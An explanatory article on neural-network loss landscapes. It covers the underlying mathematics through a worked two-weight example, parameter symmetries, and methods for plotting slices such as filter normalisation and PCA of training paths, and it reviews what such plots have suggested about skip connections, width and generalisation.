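# Loss landscapes as a way of understanding machine-learning models

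## What is a loss landscape?

A loss landscape is a machine-learning model's error pictured as a surface. Each location on the surface is one setting of the model's adjustable numbers, and the height there is the model's error at that setting. Training a model means moving downhill. Researchers plot pieces of the surface, measure how sharply it curves, and map its low points and the passes between them with methods that chemists developed for molecules. They hope to learn why training works as well as it does, why some trained models perform better on new data than others and, more ambitiously, how a trained model arrives at its answers.

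### Parameters, loss and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Most of them are weights, which set how strongly one unit feeds into the next. Setting every parameter to a specific value gives one particular function, such as one that maps photographs to the names of animals. A model with $n$ parameters is therefore a point in an $n$-dimensional space, which researchers call parameter space.

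A loss function scores how far the model's predictions are from the right answers. Plain accuracy would be too coarse for this. Tucker Kirven, in the blog post *What is a Loss Landscape?*, gives the example of a task where the right answer is 1 and anything above 0.5 counts as correct: predictions of 0.6 and 0.99 are then equally accurate, but training needs a score that registers the second as better. The height of the landscape is the average score over the training data, the definition that Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, also use. In symbols,

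$$L(\theta) = \frac{\ell_1(\theta) + \ell_2(\theta) + \cdots + \ell_m(\theta)}{m}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together, $m$ is the number of training examples, $\ell_1(\theta)$ is the error on the first example, $\ell_2(\theta)$ the error on the second, and so on.

Training usually starts from random parameters. At each step, the training program computes the gradient, the list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter. The gradient points in the direction of steepest ascent, so the program takes a small step the opposite way and repeats. This is gradient descent, and the number that scales the step is the learning rate. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slopes from a small batch of examples at each step.

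The height of the landscape is error on the *training* data. People want low error on data the model has never seen, which they check with a separate test set. Training error can be lowest at a different point from error over the whole population, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* shows with a plot of a simple case in its chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning*.

### A landscape with two parameters

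Take about the smallest network that still has layers. It multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $u$, then multiplies the result by a second weight $v$, so its output is $uvx$. Give it one training example, with input 1 and correct output 1, and use the squared error. The loss is

$$L(u,v) = (uv-1)^2$$

and the two slopes are $2v(uv-1)$ and $2u(uv-1)$. Start at $u=2$, $v=1$, where the loss is 1 and the gradient is $(2, 4)$. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step leads to $(1.8, 0.6)$. The product is now 1.08 and the loss 0.0064. A second step takes the loss to about 0.0005.

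This run is approaching a minimum, a setting from which every small change either raises the loss or leaves it unchanged. The toy model has no single lowest point, because the loss is zero wherever $uv=1$, including at $(1,1)$, $(2, 0.5)$ and $(10, 0.1)$. These minima form a hyperbola whose two branches lie along the bottoms of two long valleys, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative.

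Between the valleys, at $(0,0)$, both slopes are zero although the loss is 1. The loss falls as you move away from the origin along $u=v$ and rises as you move away along $u=-v$. This makes the origin a saddle point, shaped like a mountain pass. Any route from one valley to the other must climb to a loss of at least 1, because at least one weight has to pass through zero along the way.

To say how steep a valley is, researchers use second derivatives, which measure how fast the slopes themselves change. The table of all of them is the Hessian matrix. For the toy, at any point on the valley floor, it is

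$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2v^2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2u^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

A Hessian has a set of principal directions at right angles to one another, and the curvature along each is an eigenvalue. If the gradient is zero and all the eigenvalues are positive, the point is a minimum; if some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries and also the sum of the eigenvalues, so it measures total curvature. In the toy example, the trace is $2(u^2+v^2)$. The determinant, which equals the product of the eigenvalues, is $4u^2v^2-4$, which is zero because $uv=1$. So one eigenvalue is 0 and the other is $2(u^2+v^2)$. The zero eigenvalue is the curvature along the valley floor, where the loss is constant. A zero eigenvalue leaves the sign test undecided, but these points are still minima because their loss is zero and a squared error cannot be negative. Gan (2026), in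 *Product-Stability*, proves a general version for any loss that depends on two weights only through their product.

The curvature in the steep direction is 4 at $(1,1)$ and 200.02 at $(10, 0.1)$, even though both networks multiply their input by exactly 1 and so always give the same output. The networks differ in how they respond to a change in the weights. For an input of 1, adding 0.1 to $v$ raises the output from 1 to 1.1 at $(1,1)$ and from 1 to 2 at $(10, 0.1)$.

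Curvature also affects training. In the classical analysis that Gan starts from, gradient descent converges to a minimum only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. That limit is 0.5 at $(1,1)$ and about 0.01 at $(10, 0.1)$. A run with a learning rate of 0.1 can converge to the first point, but it moves away from the second even if it starts very close to it.

The starting point also affects where in the valley a run ends. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) shows for this same network that $u^2-v^2$ stays constant throughout training if the steps are very small. A run that begins with the two weights equal and positive therefore ends at $(1,1)$, the least sharp point of the valley. A run from $(2,1)$ ends near $(1.82, 0.55)$, where the steep curvature is about 7.2. Both runs have the same data and final function, so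 the difference in sharpness comes entirely from the random start.

### Symmetries

Going from $(1,1)$ to $(10, 0.1)$ multiplies one layer's weight by 10 and divides the next layer's by 10, so the network's output stays the same. This property, called scale symmetry, also holds in much larger networks if their units use ReLU, a common function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 also multiplies its output by 10, and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 cancels the change.

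*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) proves that, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer at any minimum where the Hessian is not zero, rescaling the layers can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large without changing the function the network computes. A difference in raw curvature between two networks may therefore reflect only the size of their weights.

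Permutation symmetry needs at least two hidden units. If one unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the other computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the output adds them, the network computes the absolute value of $x$. Swapping the units, along with all their weights, changes the first incoming weight from 1 to −1 and the second from −1 to 1. This moves the network to a different point in parameter space, but it still computes the absolute value. Halfway along the straight line between these two equivalent solutions, both incoming weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input.

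A layer with $d$ hidden units has at least $d!$ equivalent arrangements, as an exercise in *Dive into Deep Learning* has readers show. For ten units, that is at least 3,628,800. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) explains that a continuous symmetry such as rescaling stretches a minimum into a connected set, while a discrete symmetry such as permutation makes separate copies of it.

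Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have both kinds of symmetry. Each of their attention heads (the parts that let one word draw on others) compares words using two weight matrices that affect the output only through their product. Multiplying one by any invertible matrix and undoing this in the other therefore leaves the output unchanged. For a head that uses 64-dimensional comparisons, this can give 4,096 independent directions in which the loss doesn't change. Reordering the heads also leaves the output unchanged. The list of known symmetries is probably incomplete. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated search that found previously unknown symmetries and also worked on pretrained transformers.

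### Why nobody can see a whole landscape

The toy model is easy to map completely. We can compute the loss at all 100 combinations of ten values of $u$ and ten of $v$, then draw the surface. But a grid with $k$ values in each of $d$ dimensions has $k^d$ points, so the number of points grows exponentially with the number of parameters. *Landscaper* (2026), which presents a tool for analysing landscapes in several dimensions, acknowledges this limit for its own method. At ten values each, thirteen parameters would take ten trillion points. A million parameters, which is small for a modern network, would take a 1 followed by a million zeros. Each point also requires a pass through all the training data. Kirven found that even for a model with two parameters, computing the grid took slightly longer than training the model.

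Researchers look at slices of a loss landscape by computing the loss only along a line or plane through parameter space. They often first rescale the plotting directions to match the size of the network's weights, a method called filter normalisation that Li and colleagues introduced to deal with scale symmetry. Slices can be misleading. One of Kirven's plots of a 13-parameter network showed a second low point that looked just like a local minimum, but when Kirven restarted training from it, the loss kept falling in a direction outside the slice.

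Size also makes curvature hard to compute. The Hessian of a million-parameter network has a trillion entries, so researchers usually estimate only parts of it. *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard, 2026) reports in its review of the field that most of the eigenvalues cluster around zero, with a small group of large positive ones. The loss landscape of a real network is therefore flat or nearly flat in most directions, compared with half of them in the toy example.

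### Three kinds of claim

People use loss landscapes to make claims about three different things: why training succeeds, how a trained model will behave, and what computation it performs. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, the philosophers Stein and Raidl (2026) similarly distinguish not understanding how a network learned from not knowing which real-world patterns it has encoded. Researchers can make good progress on one of these problems without making any on the other.

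Training is the most natural subject for a loss landscape, because training is movement across it. Li and colleagues note that simple gradient methods often reach zero or near-zero training loss, even with randomised labels, although the surface could in theory trap them. To show that some feature of the surface explains this, a researcher has to change the feature and see whether training gets easier or harder, not just plot one successful run. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten digits and plotted the loss along the straight line from its random starting weights to its trained weights. The loss fell smoothly, and they concluded that such tasks are relatively easy to optimise. Jonathan Frankle's follow-up, *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020), found that in larger modern networks the loss stays high along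 that line until close to the end, although these networks train well.

Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, then ran the interventions, mostly on an image classifier called ResNet-18. Pre-training it on a larger image collection removed the bumps from the line and raised accuracy on the test set. Training it on less data also removed or lowered the bumps, but accuracy fell. The shape of the line therefore did not reliably predict test accuracy. However, test accuracy measures behaviour on new data, so it could change for reasons unrelated to how hard the descent was.

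Claims about a model's behaviour need evidence from outside the landscape, either its accuracy on unseen data or its performance after being disturbed. Correlation across a handful of networks is weak support. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) warns that a measure can track generalisation (performance on new data) closely without capturing its cause, so it compares groups of models that differ in only one training setting at a time. Researchers still dispute whether flat minima generalise better. Li and colleagues report a good correlation in their normalised plots, but *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) finds no good correlation in modern settings. It also matters whether the weights or the input are disturbed. The toy at $(10, 0.1)$ is fragile when its weights are rounded,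 but a change to its input affects it exactly as much as it affects the toy at $(1,1)$.

Claims about mechanism say which inputs a model relies on and what it does with them. The loss landscape gives limited evidence for such claims, because the loss measures only how wrong the model's answers are. For example, a second toy model has two inputs and outputs $ux_1 + vx_2$. If both inputs are always 1 in the training data and the correct answer is 1, the loss is $(u+v-1)^2$. Its minima again form a valley, this time a straight one, where the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and 4, the same as in the first toy at $(1,1)$. But at $(1,0)$ the model uses only the first input and at $(0,1)$ only the second, so these two solutions give different answers whenever the inputs differ. Moving along the valley floor therefore changes the mechanism here, whereas in the first toy it leaves the function unchanged,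 and the Hessian's eigenvalues can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

Knowing how a network was made is not enough to understand how it works. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. People can understand that code and read every weight after training, yet still be unable to say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

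To support a claim about mechanism, researchers need to change an input, or a unit inside the network, and check that the output changes as the proposed explanation predicts. Researchers who study mechanisms directly often fall short of this standard. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that roughly half of the claims it examined could be read as stronger than their evidence allows, and attributes this more to unsettled terminology than to bad findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes also running the same analysis on a network of the same design with random weights. If the supposed mechanism appears there too, the analysis has not found something the network learned.

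## How is a loss landscape plotted?

A slice of a loss landscape is usually the line between two networks, a plane through one network in two random directions, or a plane fitted to the path that training took.

### The line between two networks

A line plot starts from two parameter settings, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$. The researcher mixes them in varying proportions,

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

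and computes the loss of each mixture. At $\alpha=0.5$, for example, every weight is the average of the two networks' weights. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, introduced the technique to look for obstacles between a network's random start and its trained state.

The simplest example is the toy loss from the previous section. On the line from $(0.1, 0.1)$ to $(1,1)$, the loss falls from 0.98 to 0.49 halfway and 0 at the end, with no bump. On the line from $(2, 0.5)$ to $(0.5, 2)$, the loss is zero at both ends but 0.32 at the midpoint $(1.25, 1.25)$. These two solutions lie in the same curved valley, and the straight line cuts across the bend. A bump on the straight line between two solutions therefore doesn't prove that every path between them has one.

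The seven models tested included image classifiers and a language model, and the loss changed smoothly along most of the lines. One image classifier had a low barrier near its starting point, visible only in a zoomed-in plot. Another model had a second dip at high loss, but training had passed far around it. Gradient descent does not follow the line, so it may never have met the obstacles there, and it may have met others even when the line is smooth.

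The plot also depends on the choice of endpoints. In *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, Frankle drew lines to the final network from partly trained networks as well as from the random start. For two image classifiers, barriers appeared on lines starting from about step 16 of 62,560, and disappeared on lines starting after step 8,000 for one network and step 2,000 for the other. Frankle suggests that either training makes poor decisions early on, or the line from the random start is smooth only because an untrained network is so bad.

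Two further experiments are evidence against reading a bump as a sign of difficult training. Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, found that the loss usually falls all the way along the line after training with SGD, but often doesn't after training with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. The networks with bumps trained without much difficulty. Vlaar and Frankle took runs of ResNet-18 that had a bump and restarted training from the top of it. These networks started at a higher loss than a random network, but they trained faster than the originals and reached higher test accuracy.

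The groups disagree about what causes the bumps. Lucas and colleagues could produce them by making the weights move far from where they started, but Vlaar and Frankle found that how far the weights moved did not reliably predict them. *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (2022) traces the long flat stretches that Frankle saw to bias terms (the constants that a network adds to its units' inputs), the scale of the starting weights and the network's depth. It argues that these stretches do not necessarily mean that training is hard.

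### A plane in random directions

To draw a surface, the researcher picks a centre $\theta^*$, usually a trained network, and two directions $\delta$ and $\eta$. Each direction is a list of numbers with one entry for every parameter. The plot gives the value of

$$f(a,b) = L(\theta^* + a\,\delta + b\,\eta)$$

on a grid of values of $a$ and $b$. Filling $\delta$ and $\eta$ with random numbers from a bell curve avoids having to know which directions are interesting.

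Such plots can be nearly flat. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the loss on a random plane through one of their solutions and found essentially no variation. Plots can show much more variation if the plane extends further or its directions better suit the network's weights.

A different random draw of directions could give a different picture. Li and colleagues repeated one of their line plots along ten random directions, after the rescaling described below, and got very similar curves. Repeated surface plots of a deeper network differed visibly, though all of them were rugged. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard drew nine pairs of directions for small networks that solve physics equations. The loss was bowl-shaped around the solution in every plane, and saddles appeared around the random starting point. Repeating the draw is an easy check, but it only tests whether different random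 planes give similar pictures.

### Filter normalisation

A larger problem is the scale of the weights. In the toy landscape, a step of 0.1 along the direction $(1,1)$ leads from $(1,1)$ to $(1.1, 1.1)$, where the loss is 0.044. The same step leads from $(10, 0.1)$ to $(10.1, 0.2)$, where the loss is 1.04, about 24 times as high. The two starting networks are equivalent, but the step changes a weight of 10 by 1% and doubles a weight of 0.1.

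Li and colleagues' remedy is to rescale the random direction filter by filter. In an image network, a filter is a small block of weights that the network slides across the picture to detect one pattern. In an ordinary layer, they count all the weights feeding one unit as a filter. The procedure is:

1. Draw a random direction $d$ with the same shape as the network's parameters.
2. For each filter $j$ in each layer $i$, replace the matching part of the direction:

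$$d_{i,j} \leftarrow \frac{d_{i,j}}{\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}\,\lVert\theta_{i,j}\rVert$$

3. Set the entries for batch-normalisation parameters to zero, so that these stay fixed.
4. Do the same for a second random direction, then compute the loss over the grid.

The double bars stand for the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The direction for each filter is divided by its own norm and multiplied by the filter's norm, so a coefficient of 1 moves each filter by a distance equal to that filter's norm.

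Each layer of the toy network has one filter with one weight. At $(1,1)$ the direction $(1,1)$ stays the same, and at $(10, 0.1)$ it becomes $(10, 0.1)$. A step of 0.1 from $(10, 0.1)$ now leads to $(11, 0.11)$. The product of the weights there is 1.21, the same as at $(1.1, 1.1)$, so both plots show a loss of 0.044.

The plot still depends on the random draw. If the draw's two entries have opposite signs, the same step multiplies one weight by 1.1 and the other by 0.9, and the loss is only 0.0001 at either point. This direction runs almost along the valley, whereas the first draw cuts across it. Filter normalisation makes the two equivalent networks look alike, but it doesn't show which of these views you are getting.

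Step 3 is there because many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers. These rescale a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread, so the size of the filters before them doesn't matter. During training they use the mean and spread of the current batch of examples, and afterwards they use running averages stored during training. *A library for computing loss landscapes for neural networks*, a page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, offers a copy of Li and colleagues' code and gives example commands that hold the biases fixed as well.

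The running averages need different treatment on a line between two trained networks. Li and colleagues mix the two networks' averages along with their weights, because otherwise the losses at the ends of the line would not match the networks' real losses. Lucas and colleagues discard the stored averages and recompute them at each of 50 points, which requires 50 extra passes through the training data for every line.

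### The weight-decay experiment

Li and colleagues used VGG-9, a nine-layer image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, to show why scale matters. They trained the network once with batches of 128 images and once with batches of 8,192, then plotted the loss along the line between the two solutions. The small-batch solution sat in a wide dip and the large-batch solution in a sharp one. This fitted a common belief that small batches find flat minima and that flat minima do better on new data.

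Then they repeated the experiment with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights a little at every update. This time the large-batch solution looked much flatter than the small-batch one, but the small-batch network still made fewer errors on the test set.

| Weight decay | Batch size | Test error | On the line between the two solutions | After filter normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 7.37% | Wide | Wider |
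| None | 8,192 | 11.07% | Sharp | Slightly sharper |
| 0.0005 | 128 | 6.00% | Sharp | Wider |
| 0.0005 | 8,192 | 10.19% | Considerably flatter | Slightly sharper |

The reversal comes from the size of the weights. Without weight decay, the small-batch network ended up with larger weights, so a step of fixed size disturbed it less. Weight decay shrinks the weights at every update, and with 50,000 training images, batches of 128 give about 390 updates per pass through the data, while batches of 8,192 give six or seven. The small-batch network trained with weight decay therefore ended up with smaller weights and a sharper-looking dip. Because VGG-9 uses batch normalisation, this difference in scale does not affect what the network computes.

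This is good evidence that the width of a dip in an unnormalised plot can be an artefact, because changing one training setting reversed which dip looked wider without changing the order of the test errors. Li and colleagues found the same problem in a 56-layer network.

*Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* also claims that sharpness in the normalised plots tracks test error, but the support for this claim is weaker. Li and colleagues judged sharpness by eye, and the differences were subtle. They preferred filter normalisation to rescaling whole layers partly because the layer version made one network look flatter than another that had a lower test error. Since they chose the method partly for its agreement with test error, that agreement isn't independent evidence that flat minima generalise.

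*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports mostly the same results with and without normalisation, and notes that deciding what to treat as a layer can be cumbersome in a new kind of network. The normalisation formula multiplies each part of the direction by the norm of the matching filter, so a filter whose weights are all zero doesn't move. *Intriguing Properties of Dynamic Sampling Networks* (2025) encountered this problem in layers whose weights start at zero, and used information from the gradient updates to set the directions instead.

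### When the loss explodes

Gabdullin (2024), in *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes*, found that filter normalisation often fails to keep a plot readable. In some networks the loss rose so steeply away from the centre that the plot held no useful information, an effect Gabdullin calls "value explosion". It appeared under some settings in four of the five convolutional designs tested (LeNet, ResNet, AlexNet and SqueezeNet), but never in the fifth, MobileNet, or in a vision transformer. In the affected networks, standard filter normalisation always led to an explosion, and replacing the norm with a sum of absolute values only sometimes helped.

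This happens because the formula limits how far the weights move but not how much the layers' outputs change. In the toy model, a normalised step of 20 multiplies both weights by 21 and the output by 441, so the loss rises from zero to 193,600. Each further layer would multiply the output by another 21.

Gabdullin let the coefficients run from −20 to 20, whereas the example commands for Li and colleagues' code use −1 to 1. Gabdullin accepts that plotting such a large region may partly explain the finding, so it doesn't show that plots close to a solution are wrong.

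ResNet's loss exploded only when its batch-normalisation layers used their stored averages, which no longer suit the network once its weights change. Recomputing the averages from each batch gave an orderly surface. But people run trained networks with the stored averages, so this surface shows a slightly different function from the one they use. Gabdullin argues that the orderly surface may still be more meaningful, because the explosion comes from how plotting changes the weights, and concludes that the field needs a better normalisation method.

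### Plotting a training run

People often want to see the path of training drawn on the surface. Random directions are almost useless for this. Two random directions in a space with $n$ dimensions are nearly at right angles, and Li and colleagues give the typical size of the cosine of the angle between them as

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

If training moves a network with a million parameters a distance of 1, the movement along a random direction is only about 0.0008 on average, so a plot using two random directions shrinks the path to a dot. If one axis runs from the start to the solution and the other is random, the path looks like a straight line, because the random axis captures almost none of its turns.

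Li and colleagues choose the plane with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions in which a set of points varies most. They save the weights $\theta_i$ after each pass through the training data, up to the final weights $\theta_n$, and collect the differences in a matrix:

$$M = [\,\theta_0-\theta_n;\ \theta_1-\theta_n;\ \ldots;\ \theta_{n-1}-\theta_n\,]$$

PCA returns perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the variation in $M$ each accounts for. The first two become the axes of the plot.

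In their VGG-9 runs, these two directions accounted for between 40% and 90% of the variation in the path. Early in training, the path crossed the contour lines at right angles, as expected for steepest descent. Later, in runs with small batches and weight decay, it circled the solution until the learning rate dropped, then turned sharply into a nearby minimum. Li and colleagues concluded that training paths lie in a very low-dimensional space, and linked this to large, nearly bowl-shaped regions in the landscape.

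The percentage is weaker evidence than it seems. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a random walk, a path whose every step is pure chance and which responds to no landscape at all. For a long walk in a space with far more dimensions than steps, the share of the variation in component $k$ is

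$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

This gives 61% for the first component and 15% for the second, so two directions capture about three-quarters of the variance in a random walk. That total is well within Li and colleagues' range.

The shape of the path is also largely predictable. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved that a random walk's position along component $k$ follows a cosine wave that completes $k$ half-cycles over the walk. If the first coordinate is $\cos s$, the second is proportional to $\cos 2s$, which equals $2\cos^2 s - 1$, so plotting one against the other gives a parabola. The method therefore draws a smooth curve that turns back even when the path is random.

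Under PCA, the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, resembled a random walk with a strong drift. The first component held more of the variation than it would by chance, and the rest closely matched the formula for a random walk. The excess in the first component is evidence that training moves in a consistent direction over long stretches. A high total for the first two components is not evidence of this, because a random walk without drift produces one too.

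Chatzimichailidis, Pfreundt and colleagues (2019), in *GradVis*, a toolbox for plotting loss landscapes, call PCA paths useless for understanding a training run because the paths always have the same shape. They instead plot along the Hessian's directions of greatest curvature. Their objection applies more to the shape of the path than to the surface beneath it, since the loss values on the plane are real measurements regardless of the path drawn over them.

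Those values are computed on the plane, but the training path doesn't lie in it. *GradVis* moves each saved network to the nearest point on the plane and computes the loss there, so the height of each dot on the plotted path is the loss of a network that training never produced. In the blog post *Loss landscape visualization 1*, Liu (2026) tries to recover the lost detail by computing the loss on a small plane around each real point of the path, using the directions in which the weights are moving and accelerating. Liu then blends the small planes into one surface. This surface is closer to the landscape along the training path, but it is no longer a slice of that landscape.

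### Range, resolution and data

Three settings can change any of these plots, and there is no standard for them.

The first is the range, or how far the plot extends. Gabdullin calls this choice "somewhat arbitrary". A wide range can hide small features, such as the low barrier that Goodfellow and colleagues found only by zooming in. It can also include a very large loss that makes the rest of the plot look flat. Gabdullin could see the off-centre minimum in some exploding networks only after capping the loss at 100. The range needs special care without normalisation. Li and colleagues had to redraw their unnormalised plots across only one-fifth of the original width to inspect the minima.

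A plot's resolution is the number of points at which the loss is computed. To check for small bumps, Goodfellow and colleagues placed 200 points along the whole line, another 200 in its first hundredth and 200 more in its last hundredth, and they found no bumps. Frankle's 100 points were too few for ResNet-50. The loss did not fall until the end of the line, so the descent must lie between the last two points, and the plot doesn't show its shape.

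The time needed to compute a plot is roughly the number of grid points times the number of batches of data times the time for one batch. Li and colleagues took about an hour on four graphics processors to compute a 51-by-51 grid (2,601 points) for a 56-layer network. Their finest grid, 251 by 251 (63,001 points), would take about a day at the same rate. In Chatzimichailidis and colleagues' timings, going from 10 points a side to 100 raised the time from 13 seconds to 1,890 seconds. The points don't depend on one another, so many machines can share the work.

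To save time, researchers often compute the loss on part of the training data. Chatzimichailidis and colleagues used 20% of it. *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025), which plots one layer at a time, used the same 1,024 training images at all 1,600 grid points. A fresh sample at each point would add bumps unrelated to the weights. For the same reason, the instructions on PyPI leave out the random cropping and flipping of images that training often uses.

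It is less clear how large the sample should be. *Unraveling the Hessian* (2024) proves, under some assumptions, that adding one more example changes the average loss less and less as the sample grows, and confirms this on image classification. One can therefore check whether a sample is large enough by redrawing the plot with twice the data and seeing whether it changes.

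## What have the plots shown about network design?

The best-known loss-landscape plots compare image classifiers with and without skip connections. Li and colleagues drew them to find out why some deep networks train easily while similar ones hardly train at all.

### Skip connections and depth

In a simple network, each layer sees only the output of the layer before it. A skip connection carries a copy of the signal around a block of layers and adds it back at the end. If the block alone computes $f(z)$ from its input $z$, the block with a skip connection computes

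$$g(z) = f(z) + z$$

Residual networks, or ResNets, are stacks of blocks with skip connections. When a block's weights are near zero, the skip connection lets the input pass through almost unchanged. Without that connection, almost nothing would come out.

Li and colleagues made plain versions of ResNets with 20, 56 and 110 layers by removing the skip connections. They trained all six networks, with and without skip connections, on CIFAR-10 for 300 passes through the data, using SGD with momentum (which carries part of each step into the next), batches of 128 images and a weight decay of 0.0005. The learning rate started at 0.1, or 0.01 for the 110-layer plain network, and fell tenfold after 150, 225 and 275 passes. They plotted the loss around each trained network on a plane spanned by two random, filter-normalised directions.

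| Layers | Skip connections | Training error | Test error | Plot around the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | 0.29% | 7.37% | Smooth bowl |
| 20 | No | 0.56% | 8.18% | Mostly a smooth bowl |
| 56 | Yes | 0.05% | 5.89% | Smooth bowl |
| 56 | No | 6.49% | 13.31% | Rugged, and extremely high in some directions |
| 110 | Yes | 0.04% | 5.79% | Smooth bowl |
| 110 | No | 8.73% | 16.44% | More rugged, and steep in every direction |

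With skip connections, depth made little difference to the plots. The contour at a loss of 0.1 had almost the same width and shape for 20 layers as for 110. Without skip connections, the surface went from nearly convex (shaped like a single bowl) to what Li and colleagues call "chaotic" as layers were added. In large parts of the plot for the 56-layer version, the downhill direction did not point towards the solution at the centre. A 121-layer DenseNet, which has much denser skip connections, also gave a smooth plot.

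*Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Winning Lottery Tickets* (2021) replotted the same trained 56-layer plain network and found that the surface was chaotic even with a single test image, so the ruggedness does not come from averaging over many conflicting images. *Landscaper* repeated the comparison of networks with and without skip connections for a 20-layer ResNet over several training runs. Skip connections lowered its numerical measure of roughness about 40-fold, although Li and colleagues had seen hardly any difference by eye at that depth.

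The test errors mostly reflect how well the networks trained. At 110 layers, removing the skip connections raised the test error by 10.7 percentage points and the training error by 8.7 points. About four-fifths of the increase in test error therefore came from fitting the training data less well, and only the rest could have come from generalising less well.

### Width

Li and colleagues also made the 56-layer networks wider by multiplying the number of filters in each layer.

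| Filters per layer | Test error with skip connections | Test error without |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.89% | 13.31% |
| 2 times | 5.07% | 10.26% |
| 4 times | 4.34% | 9.69% |
| 8 times | 3.93% | 8.70% |

As the networks got wider, the plain networks' plots became less rugged and the ResNets' bowls became broader and flatter. But the widest plain network still made more errors than the narrowest ResNet, so extra width did not make up for the lack of skip connections here.

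These pictures led to a mathematical conjecture. The survey *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) proposes that once a plain network is wide enough, a two-dimensional slice of its loss landscape has no basins worse than the best one, and that a ResNet reaches this point at a smaller width. It also proposes that slices through narrow plain networks have many basins. The conjecture is more useful than the pictures because a single wide network with a bad basin in its slice could refute it.

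### Could a rugged landscape stop training?

Li and colleagues explain the trouble with deep plain networks as follows:

1. Each plot has a low, bowl-shaped region around the trained network, with a high, rugged region outside it.
2. Under standard schemes for choosing random weights, a network starts with a loss below 2.5. (A network that gives each of the ten classes the same probability has a loss of $\ln 10$, about 2.3.)
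3. For the ResNets and the shallow plain network, the bowl rises to a loss of 4 or more, so a random start probably lies inside it.
4. For the deep plain networks, the bowl ends at a lower loss, so a random start probably lies outside it.
5. The gradients in the rugged region carry little information about where to go, so training fails.

Li and colleagues measured the heights of the bowls. They also computed the Hessian's largest and smallest eigenvalues across three of the plots and found large negative curvature in the rugged parts. But they inferred the position of the random start from its loss alone, because their planes pass through trained networks and a random start doesn't lie on them.

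Two points with the same loss can have very different surroundings. In the toy landscape with two weights, the loss is 1 at both $(0,0)$ and $(2,1)$. Gradient descent can't leave the first point, but from the second it almost reaches the valley floor in two steps. Checking the explanation would require measuring the gradients and curvature around random starts in networks of increasing depth.

SGD could not train a 156-layer plain network, even with very low learning rates. Li and colleagues count this in favour of their hypothesis, and it fits. However, their plots need a trained network at the centre, so they have no plot of the one case where training failed completely.

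The two networks with rugged plots did train, although not well. The 56-layer plain network in the plots had a starting learning rate of 0.1. When Li and colleagues trained the same design at 0.01, the training error was 0.70% instead of 6.49%, and the test error was 10.83% instead of 13.31%. The design and the data were the same, so the landscape was too. The lower learning rate avoided most of the difficulty, so a rugged plot around one solution is weak evidence of how well the network could train with better settings.

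### What else changes without skip connections?

Removing skip connections also changes how signals and gradients travel through the network. Training computes the gradient by multiplying the blocks' slopes, working backwards from the last block. A plain block has a slope of $f'(z)$, and a skip connection adds 1 to it. If each of 20 blocks has a slope of 0.1 without skip connections, the product is $10^{-20}$, so almost no gradient reaches the first block. With skip connections, the product is $1.1^{20}$, or about 6.7.

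*ResNet* (2025), a small study, measured this effect in ResNet-18. After training without skip connections, the network had very small gradients in its early layers and lower accuracy. Gradients can also become too large. Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, showed that batch normalisation makes gradients grow exponentially with depth in a wide, fully connected network with random weights. Without skip connections, such a network becomes untrainable at large depths under common ways of setting the initial weights. Making the units behave more linearly reduced this growth and made deep networks easier to train. Li and colleagues' plain networks are ResNets with only the skip connections removed. They still use batch normalisation, so they may have the same problem.

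The same mechanism could produce the ruggedness in the plots. Moving away from the centre of a plot disturbs every layer at once. In a plain network, each layer works on the disturbed output of the previous one, so the same step on the plot can disrupt a 110-layer network far more than a 20-layer one. A skip connection preserves more of the original signal. Poor signal flow may therefore cause both the rugged plot and the failed training, in which case the ruggedness need not be what stops training.

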